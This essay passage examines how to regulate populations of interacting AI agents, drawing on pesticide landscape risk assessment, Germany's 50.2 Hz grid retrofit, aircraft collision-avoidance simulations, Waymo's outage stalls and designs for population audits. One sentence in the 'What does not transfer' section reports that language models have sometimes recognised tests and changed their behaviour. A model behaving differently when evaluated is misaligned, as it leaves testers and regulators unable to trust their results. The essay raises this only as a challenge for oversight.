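Financial regulators can rely on a venue to halt trading when something goes wrong, but pesticide regulators can't recall a chemical once farmers have sprayed it. They depend heavily on tests before sale, and they test one product at a time, although farmers may use it on thousands of fields in the same season. Ecologists have argued for decades about whether such tests can show what happens across a whole landscape.

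### Choosing what to protect

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) divide an assessment into three phases. In problem formulation, assessors decide what to protect, describe how a chemical might harm it, and plan the work. In the analysis phase, they estimate how much of the chemical will reach living things and how much harm a given amount does. In risk characterisation, they combine the two estimates, explain how confident they are, and report to the officials who will make the decision.

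The first phase requires an "assessment endpoint", which pairs something worth protecting with a measurable attribute of it. "Salmon reproduction and population recruitment" qualifies. EPA rejects "ecological integrity" as too vague because it doesn't specify what to measure.

Assessors of a pesticide's risk to bees could choose to protect individual insects, colonies, the wild bees of a region, or pollination as a service to farmers, and the choice can decide the result. A honey bee colony can lose some of its workers and replace them, so a pesticide might kill bees without harming the colony. Honey bees might also pollinate crops well while a rare wild bee species disappears.

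How much harm to allow is partly a political decision. In 2021, EU agriculture ministers agreed that a pesticide may shrink a honey bee colony by at most 10%, but they set no figure for bumble bees or solitary bees because they had too little data. Officials have yet to define goals for several other groups, including soil organisms and wild plants, according to *Environmental risk assessment of pesticides* from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticide safety for the EU.

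Assessors also have to consider what the protected species depends on. Young freshwater mussels spend a month attached to the gills of a fish, and each mussel species needs a particular fish species. In EPA's example, something that does mussels no direct harm can still wipe them out by removing the fish, and a test on mussels alone would not detect this danger.

### The tiers of a pesticide assessment

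Testing everything in realistic conditions would be slow and expensive, so assessors begin with simple, cautious tests and move to more realistic ones if necessary. The exact steps vary by country and by group of species but broadly follow this order.

| Method | What assessors examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-species test | Animals or plants of one species in a laboratory | Other species and other chemicals |
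| Risk quotient | Expected exposure divided by the harmful level | Indirect effects, such as loss of food |
| Species sensitivity distribution | How the harmful level varies across many species | Effects of one species on another |
| Enclosed model ecosystem | Several species together in a tank or pond | Large predators and migration |
| Field study | A treated field or plot | Effects of treating the surroundings too |
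| Landscape model | A simulation of many fields over several seasons | Anything absent from the data or the model |

A species sensitivity distribution combines many single-species tests. Assessors might test 20 species, plot the concentration that harms each one, and estimate the concentration at which 5% of all species would be harmed. The estimate covers untested species if the 20 are representative.

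Buddendorf, Wipfler and colleagues simulated insecticide use in the orchards of a Belgian river catchment in *Aquatic Risks at the Landscape Scale* (2023). Their landscape model, developed partly at the pesticide maker Bayer, tracks the insecticide from the orchards into the water and estimates its effects on aquatic life over space and time. They note that regulators have no concrete guidance on how to use such models.

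A product that passes an early test usually isn't tested further. This saves effort, but assessors then look for large-scale effects mainly in products that have already caused concern at a small scale. If a harm appears only at scale, the early tests will give assessors no reason to look for it.

### One quotient, many fields

Suppose that 5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of an insecticide kill half of the bees that swallow it, and that a bee feeding only on treated flowers swallows 0.45 nanograms a day. The risk quotient is

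0.45 / 5 = 0.09

*Non-Targeted and Targeted Screening of Organic Contaminants in Honeybees’ Death Incidents*, a study of bee deaths in Greece, follows European and American recommendations in treating a quotient above 0.1 as a potential risk and one above 0.4 as a high risk of acute poisoning. The insecticide's quotient is below both limits.

Treating more fields does not change the quotient, because the calculation already assumes that all the bee's food comes from treated fields. A worst-case assumption can therefore let a test of one product cover some effects of scale, but not the effects of other products. If a farmer treats the same crop with five insecticides that each have a quotient of 0.09, the bee swallows all five, and the quotients add up to 0.45. Adding them assumes that the chemicals' effects are roughly additive, which EPA considers common but not universal.

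The number of fields matters much more for recovery. EU rules let a pesticide kill harmless insects and spiders within the crop if their numbers recover within a year, and assessors usually check for recovery on small plots. Topping, Kjær and colleagues (2014) point out in *Recovery based on plot experiments is a poor predictor* that these checks leave out the surrounding populations from which new animals arrive.

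Suppose a landscape has 100 fields with 1,000 beetles in each, and spraying kills 80% of the beetles in a field. The survivors then double in number, up to a limit of 1,000 per field, and spread evenly across the landscape before the next year's spraying.

| Fields sprayed each year | Beetles left just after the first spraying | Beetles a year later | Beetles after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
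| 50 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 44% | 88% | 28% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 0.01% |

A trial on one field would accurately show a full recovery within a year. The population across the landscape also recovers every year as long as farmers spray no more than 62 of the 100 fields. If they spray more, it shrinks year after year, even though the product and the dose per field are the same. As with the trading agents that sold into a falling market, there is little sign of trouble until the landscape is close to its limit.

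Topping and Kjær's team studied the same problem with far more detailed simulations of a spider and a beetle, varying the area treated and how long the pesticide lasted. They concluded that recovery on a plot poorly predicts the pesticide's effect on the population across a landscape.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues. Farmers often coat seeds with them, and traces later reach the nectar and pollen. The EU approved three of the most widely used, clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid, between 2006 and 2008. All three are extremely toxic to bees, so the approvals depended on bees being exposed to very little of them. The standard laboratory tests at the time mainly checked whether adult honey bees died within a few days.

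Later research found subtler harm. *Honey Bee Colony Health in Thiamethoxam‐Treated Sugar Beet Fields*, a 2025 field study, summarises laboratory and semi-field evidence that even low doses can impair bees' foraging, navigation, learning, immunity and reproduction. Researchers may count a bee as a survivor in the laboratory even though its colony would lose it in the field because it cannot find its way home.

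Field trials gave conflicting answers, partly because of their design. A Bayer-funded trial in Ontario, published in 2007, found no lasting harm to honey bee colonies beside treated oilseed rape. But each field covered only one hectare, and honey bees forage over several kilometres, so colonies beside treated fields could feed elsewhere and colonies beside untreated fields could reach treated ones.

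In 2015, Swedish researchers led by Maj Rundlöf reported a trial on 16 large oilseed rape fields, half of them sown with seed coated in clothianidin and a second insecticide. The treated fields had fewer wild bees, and bumble bee colonies beside them grew less. The researchers detected no effect on honey bee colonies, the usual subject of regulatory tests.

A trial at 33 sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary followed in 2017. Ben Woodcock led it, and most of the funding came from Bayer and Syngenta, which make these insecticides. In Hungary, honey bee colonies exposed to clothianidin were 24% smaller the following spring. In Germany, the researchers found some positive effects on honey bees while the crop was flowering. They suggested that the German colonies were healthier and had more wild flowers to feed on. If so, the harm depended on the landscape as well as the insecticide, so testing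 the insecticide alone could not have predicted it.

Small trials can also miss effects that regulators consider unacceptable. Suppose the average size of untreated colonies varies between fields with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 64 treated and 64 untreated fields. With eight of each, they could reliably detect only reductions of about 30% or more. Pairing similar fields and measuring colonies beforehand reduces the number of fields needed, but "no significant effect" in a small trial is still weak evidence of safety.

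In 2013, before the two larger trials were published, the European Commission restricted the three insecticides on crops that attract bees, after EFSA had identified high risks to bees and gaps in the data. In 2018, after a further review, the Commission banned all use outside permanent greenhouses.

The lack of population tests is only partly to blame, because longer laboratory tests on more kinds of bee would have revealed some of the harm. EFSA has since moved towards such tests. Its 2013 guidance covered bumble bees and solitary bees, and the 2023 revision emphasises long exposure to low doses. But practice has been slow to follow. A project summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes current assessments as focused almost exclusively on honey bees and single substances.

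### The dispute over landscape effects

In *Toward pesticidovigilance*, Milner and Boyd (2017) say it is false to assume that a chemical that passes laboratory and field trials is harmless when farmers use it on an industrial scale. Boyd was then chief scientific adviser to Britain's environment department. He and Milner estimate that the total neonicotinoid dose across the British landscape quadrupled between 2000 and 2014. No rule limited that total, so it depended on how much farmers wanted to buy.

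Milner and Boyd contrast pesticides with medicines. After a medicine goes on sale, doctors and patients report side effects to national databases, and regulators look for patterns that were too rare to appear in trials. Pesticides have no equivalent system for environmental effects during normal use. Milner and Boyd propose that manufacturers and growers monitor use and effects according to plans registered in advance, so that nobody can choose afterwards which data to collect.

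Topping, Aldrich and Berny (2020), in *Overhaul environmental risk assessment for pesticides*, argue that several assumptions behind pesticide approval fail in modern farmland and that these failures can reinforce one another. For instance, a sprayed field recovers more slowly if nearby hedges and meadows are gone, because fewer animals live close enough to recolonise it. A product that is acceptable in a varied landscape could therefore be harmful in a uniform one.

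Pesticide makers dispute how much harm regulation has missed. In *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* (2025), Schriever, Jene and colleagues, who work for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German trade association, attribute the decline in biodiversity mainly to land-use change, overexploitation and climate change. They add that banning a herbicide may do little good if farmers plough instead, since ploughing destroys the same plants and can harm ground-nesting birds.

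A German stream survey shows how hard the matter is to settle. Duquesne, Aldrich and colleagues, in *Advancing environmental risk assessment (ERA) of plant protection products*, cite its finding that 81% of the sites studied missed ecological targets related to pesticides. The survey team based this on the small animals living in each stream, using an index designed to isolate the effect of pesticides. Schriever and colleagues reply that the stream's shape, or chemicals from road runoff and wastewater, might also affect the index. They cite another study of some of the same sites, which found that road chemicals were the main cause of toxicity in laboratory tests on cells and small organisms.

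The two sides also disagree about whether exposure models are accurate. Schriever's team finds that measured concentrations only occasionally exceed the predictions, and then only slightly. *Problem formulation and conceptual framework for landscape-based environmental risk assessment of pesticides* (Fernandez-Agudo, Aldrich and colleagues, August 2026) cites repeated observations that the models often underestimate exposure. Better records of where and when farmers spray would help resolve this, because researchers could compare each measurement with the amount used nearby.

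There is less disagreement about what regulators examine. Schriever and colleagues correctly point out that national authorities assess the combined effect of the active substances within one product, but also accept that assessments do not cover the series of different sprays used over a season or effects across a landscape. The critics are therefore right that the procedure has a gap, though it remains uncertain how much of the damage to wildlife results from it.

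Cost is a more serious objection to filling the gap. An American pesticide already typically needs more than 100 studies, according to *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment* (Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues, 2021), a paper with co-authors at Syngenta. Landscape models also need data on crops, soils, weather and farmers' habits, much of which governments collect but don't share. Most ecological models have been checked against only a few landscapes. EPA advises treating such models as hypothetical until someone has tested them against field data, and warns that their output can look more certain than it is.

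Duquesne and colleagues, many of whom work for regulators, suggest a compromise. Researchers would run the complex landscape models and use the results to design simpler tools for everyday assessments. In the beetle example, the full simulation might produce a single rule that farmers should spray no more than 60 of the 100 fields in a year. An assessor could apply this rule without running the simulation, but someone would still have to count the sprayed fields.

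### EFSA's work on whole systems

EFSA has supported this research for several years. Its 2021 opinion on honey bees, *A systems-based approach to the environmental risk assessment of multiple stressors*, proposes combining a computer model of a colony with data from "sentinel" hives on farmland. It also proposes using the hives' data to check and correct the model after approval. EFSA (2025) reported in November on a project that was surveying habitats and wildlife in 60 field areas to build realistic landscape scenarios.

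The scheme that Fernandez-Agudo and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most detailed recent proposal. Some of the team work at EFSA, but the views are their own. It has seven levels:

- Levels 1 and 2 are today's assessments of an active substance, the chemical that kills the pest, and of a product that contains it.
- Levels 3 and 4 add up the exposure from all products that contain the same active substance.
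- Level 5 considers the different substances that farmers are likely to use on the same crop.
- Level 6 examines all authorised products across a region or country.
- Level 7 compares the results with other aims, such as food production and biodiversity.

Authorities would still approve each product at level 2. Assessments at higher levels would check whether approved products were safe in combination, and authorities could change the conditions of use if they were not. A company would not have to prove before sale that its product was safe alongside every other product, which would be nearly impossible.

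The scheme is not yet ready for use and does not specify which authority would do what. The team expects parts of it to enter regulation within five to ten years, starting with shared exposure scenarios and totals for single substances. EFSA is finishing a statement on indirect effects, such as birds going hungry because a pesticide has killed the insects they eat.

### What transfers to AI agents

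Under EU pesticide law, the EU approves the active substance and national authorities then authorise products, much as the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and the systems built on them. But the AI Act has no equivalent of levels 3 and 4. If an authority combined the results of all the agents built on one model, it could find the 50 applicants in the earlier example whom all ten ranking agents reject.

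Protection goals also transfer well to AI agents. "Safe interaction between agents" is as vague as "ecological integrity". A usable goal might be to limit the share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects, or the profit margin on petrol in towns with two or three stations. Someone with political authority would have to choose the goal and the limit, as EU ministers did for honey bee colonies, because testers cannot settle either by running more simulations.

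Tiers could keep costs down, since most agents probably don't need elaborate tests. But the rule for moving up a tier would have to be different. Each of the ten ranking agents wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified applicants, so a system that reserved population tests for agents with poor individual results might never test them together. The number of users, or the share of agents that run on one model, would be a better trigger for population tests.

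Monitoring after approval may be the most useful part of the analogy, because ecologists monitor streams and hives as well as products. A damaged stream can reveal the combined effect of chemicals from many companies before anyone knows which of them is responsible. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, each provider monitors its own product. Germany's petrol price records are closer to the ecological approach and let researchers detect an effect that no single software vendor had reason to report. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* suggests monitoring the same landscapes that assessors have modelled, so that each approval also tests the model's predictions. A regulator could likewise model and monitor a few marketplaces.

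### What does not transfer

An EU pesticide licence typically lasts 10 to 15 years, so a three-year study can still affect how farmers use the product. AI agent providers may replace the underlying model several times in those three years, and each replacement could make the earlier results irrelevant. This weakens the case for long trials of particular agents, but not for protection goals or for monitoring the agents' surroundings, which remain useful whichever version is running. Software also has an advantage over pesticides, because testers can copy agents and repeat a simulated year many times in a day.

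Agents and their providers can also respond strategically. Language models have sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, which a beetle in a trial does not do. If a stricter tier applied above a certain number of users, a provider might split one agent into several nominally separate products. Ecologists are used to populations that adapt, such as pests that evolve resistance to pesticides, but evolution takes generations and is not a deliberate response to regulation.

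A pesticide does not react to the living things it affects, whereas AI agents react to one another. Each agent is therefore both a possible cause of harm and part of the environment in which the others operate. In the beetle example, the share of fields sprayed was enough on its own to predict the outcome. But a population of pricing agents may behave differently depending on which agents are in it, even if their number stays the same.

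Finally, ecologists can often compare treated fields with untreated ones, or with records from before a product existed, though even for them this is difficult. Researchers in the 2017 trial found traces of imidacloprid in nests although they had not used it, probably because it remained in the environment from earlier years. For AI agents, few such records exist. Nobody routinely measures how many qualified applicants are rejected by every employer, so a regulator who found 50 of them could not tell whether human recruiters would have rejected fewer. Companies still rarely connect their agents to other firms' agents, so authorities have time to start collecting these figures before such connections become common.

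## Can a population hazard be written into the test for one unit?

A regulator could study a population first and then turn the findings into a requirement that each unit can meet on its own. Electricity and aviation regulators already do this, and Duquesne and colleagues suggested something similar for pesticides, using complex landscape models to set simple everyday rules. Regulators would still certify one product at a time and wouldn't have to assemble the whole population for each new one.

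### The 50.2 hertz problem

Europe's connected power grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). Its frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Germany's connection rules therefore used to make generators on local low-voltage networks disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Disconnecting one rooftop solar system was harmless and even slightly helpful, because it removed surplus power. The system's inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid, complied with the rule by switching off at 50.2 Hz.

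By 2011, hundreds of thousands of inverters were set to switch off at 50.2 Hz. If a disturbance had pushed the grid's frequency that high on a sunny day, they would all have switched off together and turned a small surplus into a huge shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, an account by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), puts the possible loss at about 9 gigawatts (GW), the output of 9 to 13 large power plants. The European grid's balancing reserve could cover only 3 GW, so a blackout was possible.

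FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), conducted jointly by network operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings. Their combined capacity was about 9 GW, an average of 29 kW each. At full output, it would take about 105,000 average systems to use up the reserve, so a test of one inverter could not reveal the danger. The standard itself had created the conditions for a correlated failure, and enforcing it more strictly would have made things worse, because an inverter that violated it by staying on would have helped the grid.

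FNN's study proposed that some inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. If each one cut its output by 4% for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, 9 GW of solar power would fall by only 0.36 GW at 50.3 Hz, well within the reserve. Other inverters would still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies, spread randomly by type of inverter. The study also set conditions for reconnecting, since a simultaneous return could disturb the grid again.

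A gradual reduction in output is easier to certify than a spread of cut-off points. A laboratory can feed one inverter an artificial frequency signal and check that its output falls gradually. But a test of one inverter shows only its own cut-off point, so someone also has to check that other inverters have different ones.

The retrofit was slow, mainly because a technician had to visit most of the sites. FNN's study estimated that it would take about three years and cost €65–175 million, or roughly €200–550 per system. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, which kept most family homes out of the programme. The regulator could exempt them because only the total mattered, and the remaining abrupt cut-offs would be small enough for the reserve to cover.

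A government ordinance that took effect in July 2012 required network operators to carry out and pay for the work, and system owners to cooperate. By August 2014, about 200,000 systems had new settings, according to pv magazine (2014), which attributes delays to the number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and inverter makers.

Meanwhile, engineers had found a similar danger at low frequencies. BMWi reports that plants with a total capacity of 27 GW, including wind farms and biomass plants, would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. The government approved a second retrofit, of about 21,000 plants, in December 2014.

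Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that it has already helped stabilise the grid's frequency. A unit standard can therefore control a population hazard, but only if someone keeps checking how the units behave together. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, published by DNV, a company that tests and certifies energy equipment, also recommends system testing on top of component testing.

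### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Aviation regulators examine interactions before they set the standard for a single unit. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses. The system projects both aircraft's paths forward and compares climbing with descending, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the mildest manoeuvre that leaves enough. Aircraft can also exchange data about which way each will go, so that they don't both climb.

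A test of one aircraft could confirm that the equipment detects traffic and displays instructions, but not whether following them prevents collisions. Engineers therefore build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft typically move when they come close to each other. They draw a large number of encounters from the model, simulate each one with and without the system, and compare the results:

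risk ratio = (chance of a collision with the system) / (chance of a collision without it)

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk about eightfold when only one aircraft has it. Engineers estimate the effect separately for encounters where both have it. The distinction matters for any new system because it has to work alongside aircraft with older equipment or none. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes shared sets of encounters, some with helicopters, that researchers use to compare systems.

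Engineers tested TCAS's successor, ACAS X, in the same way. In large sets of simulated encounters, it led to 17–54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The American standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. Manufacturers can now build to the standard without simulating the whole airspace themselves.

The simulations are only as accurate as their assumptions about how people behave. In July 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany and 71 people died, although both aircraft had working TCAS. One crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The other received a TCAS instruction to climb but obeyed an air traffic controller who had told it to descend.

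Assumptions also become outdated. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS was designed for the aircraft and traffic densities of the 1990s, and that it now gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Changing its rules is difficult because even a small adjustment can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict.

### The stalled robotaxis of San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, controls all its cars, so its fleet is a multi-agent system, not a population. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

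Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

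*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

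A simple model shows how fleet size can matter. Suppose that, during a power cut, each car needs a confirmation after every 30 minutes of driving, on average, and that ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour, enough for 600 cars. In a larger fleet, requests queue up and cars stop to wait, until only 600 are still moving.

| Cars in the fleet | Cars standing still | Average time at a standstill |
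|---|---|---|
| 400 | About 7 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 1,000 | 50 minutes |

A test of one car would show a cautious vehicle that pauses for half a minute twice an hour. A regulator could use the model to set a requirement for each car by dividing the workers' capacity by the fleet size. With 800 cars, each could send at most 1.5 requests per hour of driving during a power cut. With 1,600 cars, the limit would be 0.75 unless the company hired more workers.

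These figures are invented. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to disclose its real ratio of remote workers to cars at a city hearing in March. But Waymo's explanation fits the model. It says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. It has since begun to tell cars when an area has lost power, so they send fewer requests, and has set up an alert for sudden surges.

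Crash statistics would barely show such a failure, because a car that waits at a junction rarely hits anything. The jam is therefore consistent with Waymo's own figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, which Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit fleet size. These requirements apply to the company's whole operation, which suits a failure that no single car causes.

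The new reporting rules are less suitable. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report whether several of their cars became immobilised at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it. More than 96% of December's stops would not have qualified, even though a queue of stopped cars can block a street before they drive on by themselves.

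Later jams had different causes. On 4 July 2026, with crowds in the city for the fireworks, several Waymos ran out of battery power and traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them, according to The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, cars blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets. A limit on confirmation requests would probably not have prevented either jam.

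After the July jam, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to require proof that driverless systems can handle large-scale incidents (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). This requirement would cover more causes of such incidents than a rule for each car, but testing whether a system meets it would take a fleet or a good simulation of one.

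### When a unit rule is enough

A regulator has to know about a hazard before it can write a rule against it. German engineers could calculate the danger at 50.2 Hz in advance because they knew how each inverter would react and roughly how many there were. There are few recorded serious accidents between different companies' language-model agents, and nobody has a full list of what such agents can do. A regulator could write rules against the failures that researchers have produced in simulations, but the next failure might be different, as it was for Waymo.

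The environment also has to stay much the same for as long as the rule applies. The grid's target frequency is always 50 Hz and an inverter's settings rarely change once it is installed, yet the original rule still became dangerous as solar power spread. TCAS's assumptions held for years before busier skies made its alerts a nuisance. A population of AI agents can change within weeks, when a provider replaces a model or a popular new agent appears.

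The rule also needs a trigger that each unit can measure and a tester can reproduce. Every inverter on the grid responds to the same frequency, and TCAS calculates the time until two aircraft are closest. An AI agent might react to a news story, a supplier's refusal or the wording of another agent's message. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment, changing a few phrases in the instructions altered prices, so a test with one wording may reveal little about how an agent will behave with another.

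Interactions between inverters and between aircraft are also easy to summarise. The inverters' effects add up to one total, and most aircraft encounters involve two aircraft for about a minute. If the outcome depends on which agents are present and what they have learnt about one another, a regulator may have no single number to divide among them. Even in trading, where the total effect is easier to measure, each broker sets its own order limits and nobody derives them from what the market can absorb.

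Unit rules are therefore most promising for narrow, mechanical parts of an agent's behaviour. Putting the rule in the harness that runs the model also helps, because ordinary software can enforce a limit whatever text the model produces.

### A candidate rule: random delays before retrying

Suppose a payment service that can handle 1,000 requests a second fails briefly, leaving 60,000 agents waiting to pay. If every agent tries again exactly one minute later, the service receives 60,000 requests in one second and fails again. If each agent instead picks a random moment within the next two minutes, the service receives about 500 requests a second and can serve them all.

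Network engineers have long used random delays for this purpose, and the spread of cut-off frequencies in Germany works on the same principle. A certification rule could require an agent's harness to wait for a random time after a failed request, and to double the range of possible delays after each further failure. The range has to grow because an agent has no way to detect how many others are waiting. With 240,000 agents, a two-minute range would produce 2,000 requests a second, which is too many. Two doublings would extend the range to eight minutes and reduce the rate to 500 requests a second.

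A requirement to randomize retry delays can be tested on one agent. The tester connects it to a dummy service that always fails, repeats the trial a few hundred times, and checks that the delays are spread across the required range. The tester also has to start several copies at the same moment to check that they don't all generate the same "random" delays. Replacing the model would not change the result as long as the harness stayed the same.

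The rule works only if nearly every agent follows it. If 2% of the 60,000 agents retried every second, they would send 1,200 requests a second and could keep the service down by themselves. Retrying that often would also benefit an agent, since it would be likely to get through first. Germany could exempt small solar systems because their total effect was limited, but here even a small group of exempt agents could cause the failure. The service would still need its own limit on requests from each agent.

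An eight-minute delay may not matter for a hotel booking, but it could matter for a hospital's order of medicine. The rule would therefore need exceptions, and every provider would have an incentive to call its own requests urgent.

An agent might also get around the delay without breaking the rule. If the payment service is down, the model may try another one. That is sensible for one customer, but if all 60,000 agents choose the same backup at once, the backup may fail too. The harness could also delay the first request to a backup, but it would have to detect that the new request serves the same purpose as the old one.

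Random timing helps only when the harm comes from many agents acting at the same moment. It would not help the 50 applicants whom all 200 employers reject, because they would still have no job if the rejections arrived on different days.

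## How could an auditor test a population of agents?

A rule for single agents can only guard against a hazard that someone has already found. In a population audit, the auditor looks for undiscovered hazards by examining how agents interact in simulations, controlled trials or live data. An auditor could do this in six steps, which the table applies to an online marketplace whose sellers use 50 types of pricing agent.

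| Step | In the marketplace |
|---|---|
| Define the population | Every agent that sets prices there, plus outside agents that noticeably affect those prices |
| Choose the harm | Prices more than 5% above the competitive level |
| Sample the agents | 100 groups of ten types, and a few simulations of the whole market |
| Run stress scenarios | A jump in costs, a new discount seller, the sudden exit of a large seller |
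| Compare with live data | Predicted and actual prices, in product categories with few agents and with many |
| Set the conditions for lapse | New models, new marketplace rules, or live prices far from the prediction |

### The boundary and the harm

An auditor can start with the marketplace's own register of agents, but the register is incomplete. If sellers' agents copy prices from a rival website, the agents on that website influence prices too. The auditor can add an outside agent to the simulation to see whether it matters, then remove it if prices barely change.

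*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a useful protocol in which auditors record the population behind each piece of evidence and give a reason for every exclusion. This would make it harder for a marketplace to leave out an inconvenient seller without anyone noticing. The open web has no register of agents, so auditors there can study only the agents they encounter, and their findings apply only to those agents.

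The auditor needs a baseline for measuring the harm, here the competitive price, as well as a limit on it. In a simulation, the auditor sets the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand and can calculate the competitive price from them. In the live marketplace, the auditor would need the sellers' real costs, which the sellers may not want to disclose.

### Too many combinations

An auditor has to define a "type" of agent as a complete configuration of model, agent software and standing instructions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that neither the agent software nor the model predicted how well a combination of the two would score. Testing each type once is also not enough. In the same study, detecting the effect of a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart took roughly 39 to 113.

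Fifty types can form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows quickly.

| Types in a group | Possible groups | Simulations at 21 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 25,725 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 411,600 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 4,836,300 |

These figures leave out groups in which a type meets copies of itself, although that will often happen in a real market.

Software engineers have a partial solution called a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings, or every triple, at least once. It saves work because one test can include many pairs. For example, a simulated market with ten types of agent contains 45. Even 100 such markets picked at random would include about 98% of all pairs, 46% of the triples and 9% of the groups of four.

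How much an auditor would catch by testing combinations of agents depends on how many agents it takes to cause a failure. The method assumes that most failures need only a few factors to coincide (*TestifAI*, 2026). Research cited in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) found that testing every pair of settings would detect 70% of faults in real software, and testing every triple would detect 90%. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) puts the figure for pairs at about half. Both papers report that testing every group of six settings catches nearly all faults.

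Those figures come from ordinary software, in which a bug appears whenever certain settings coincide. A market crash that needs 50 sellers would not appear in any group of four or ten, so the auditor also needs some simulations of the whole market, with realistic numbers of each type of agent. Even in smaller groups, eight well-behaved agents might hide the effect of a harmful pair. If a group fails, a covering array does not identify the agents responsible, so the auditor has to remove agents one at a time and rerun the simulation.

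### Which agents to sample

Sampling agents by market share gives the best estimate of what usually happens, but it can miss small providers almost entirely. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses figures in which one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and the smallest of five for 1%. If shopping agents had the same shares and an auditor drew ten at random, about eight would run on the leading provider's models, and about nine in ten such samples would contain no agent from the smallest provider.

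Sampling agents by shared model and giving each one the same inputs is better for finding correlated failures. Agents that share a model can still behave differently, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found when they changed a few phrases in their pricing agents' instructions. Testing only one agent per model could therefore miss these differences, although it would reduce 50 types to perhaps five.

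An auditor who samples by criticality chooses the agents whose failure would do the most damage, such as one that orders medicines for hospitals or one whose prices many others copy. These agents may not have a large market share.

An auditor could combine all three methods, perhaps drawing 60 of the 100 groups by market share, building 20 around a shared model and including a critical agent in the other 20. The auditor should keep the three sets of results separate, because the last 40 groups are deliberately unrepresentative and would distort an average. Random sampling can also miss rare dangers, because if one group in 1,000 is dangerous, 100 random groups will include no dangerous ones about 90% of the time.

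### Putting the population under stress

An auditor could place the agents in a simulated marketplace, similar to the tanks in which ecologists keep several species together, and disturb it to see what happens. The test could run in rounds, as the Bank of England's exercise with about 50 financial firms did. That exercise's first round began in November 2023, and the final report came out a year later, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Most software agents could respond to each other directly and finish many rounds in a day. In October 2026, the Bank was considering a future exercise on turmoil caused by AI but had not made a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

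The auditor should use the real agents wherever possible, because testing substitutes can produce the wrong result. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, put two kinds of AI into the same simulated financial environment with the same goals. Simple programs, which learned by trial and error, coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to this, but their behaviour was more varied and harder to predict.

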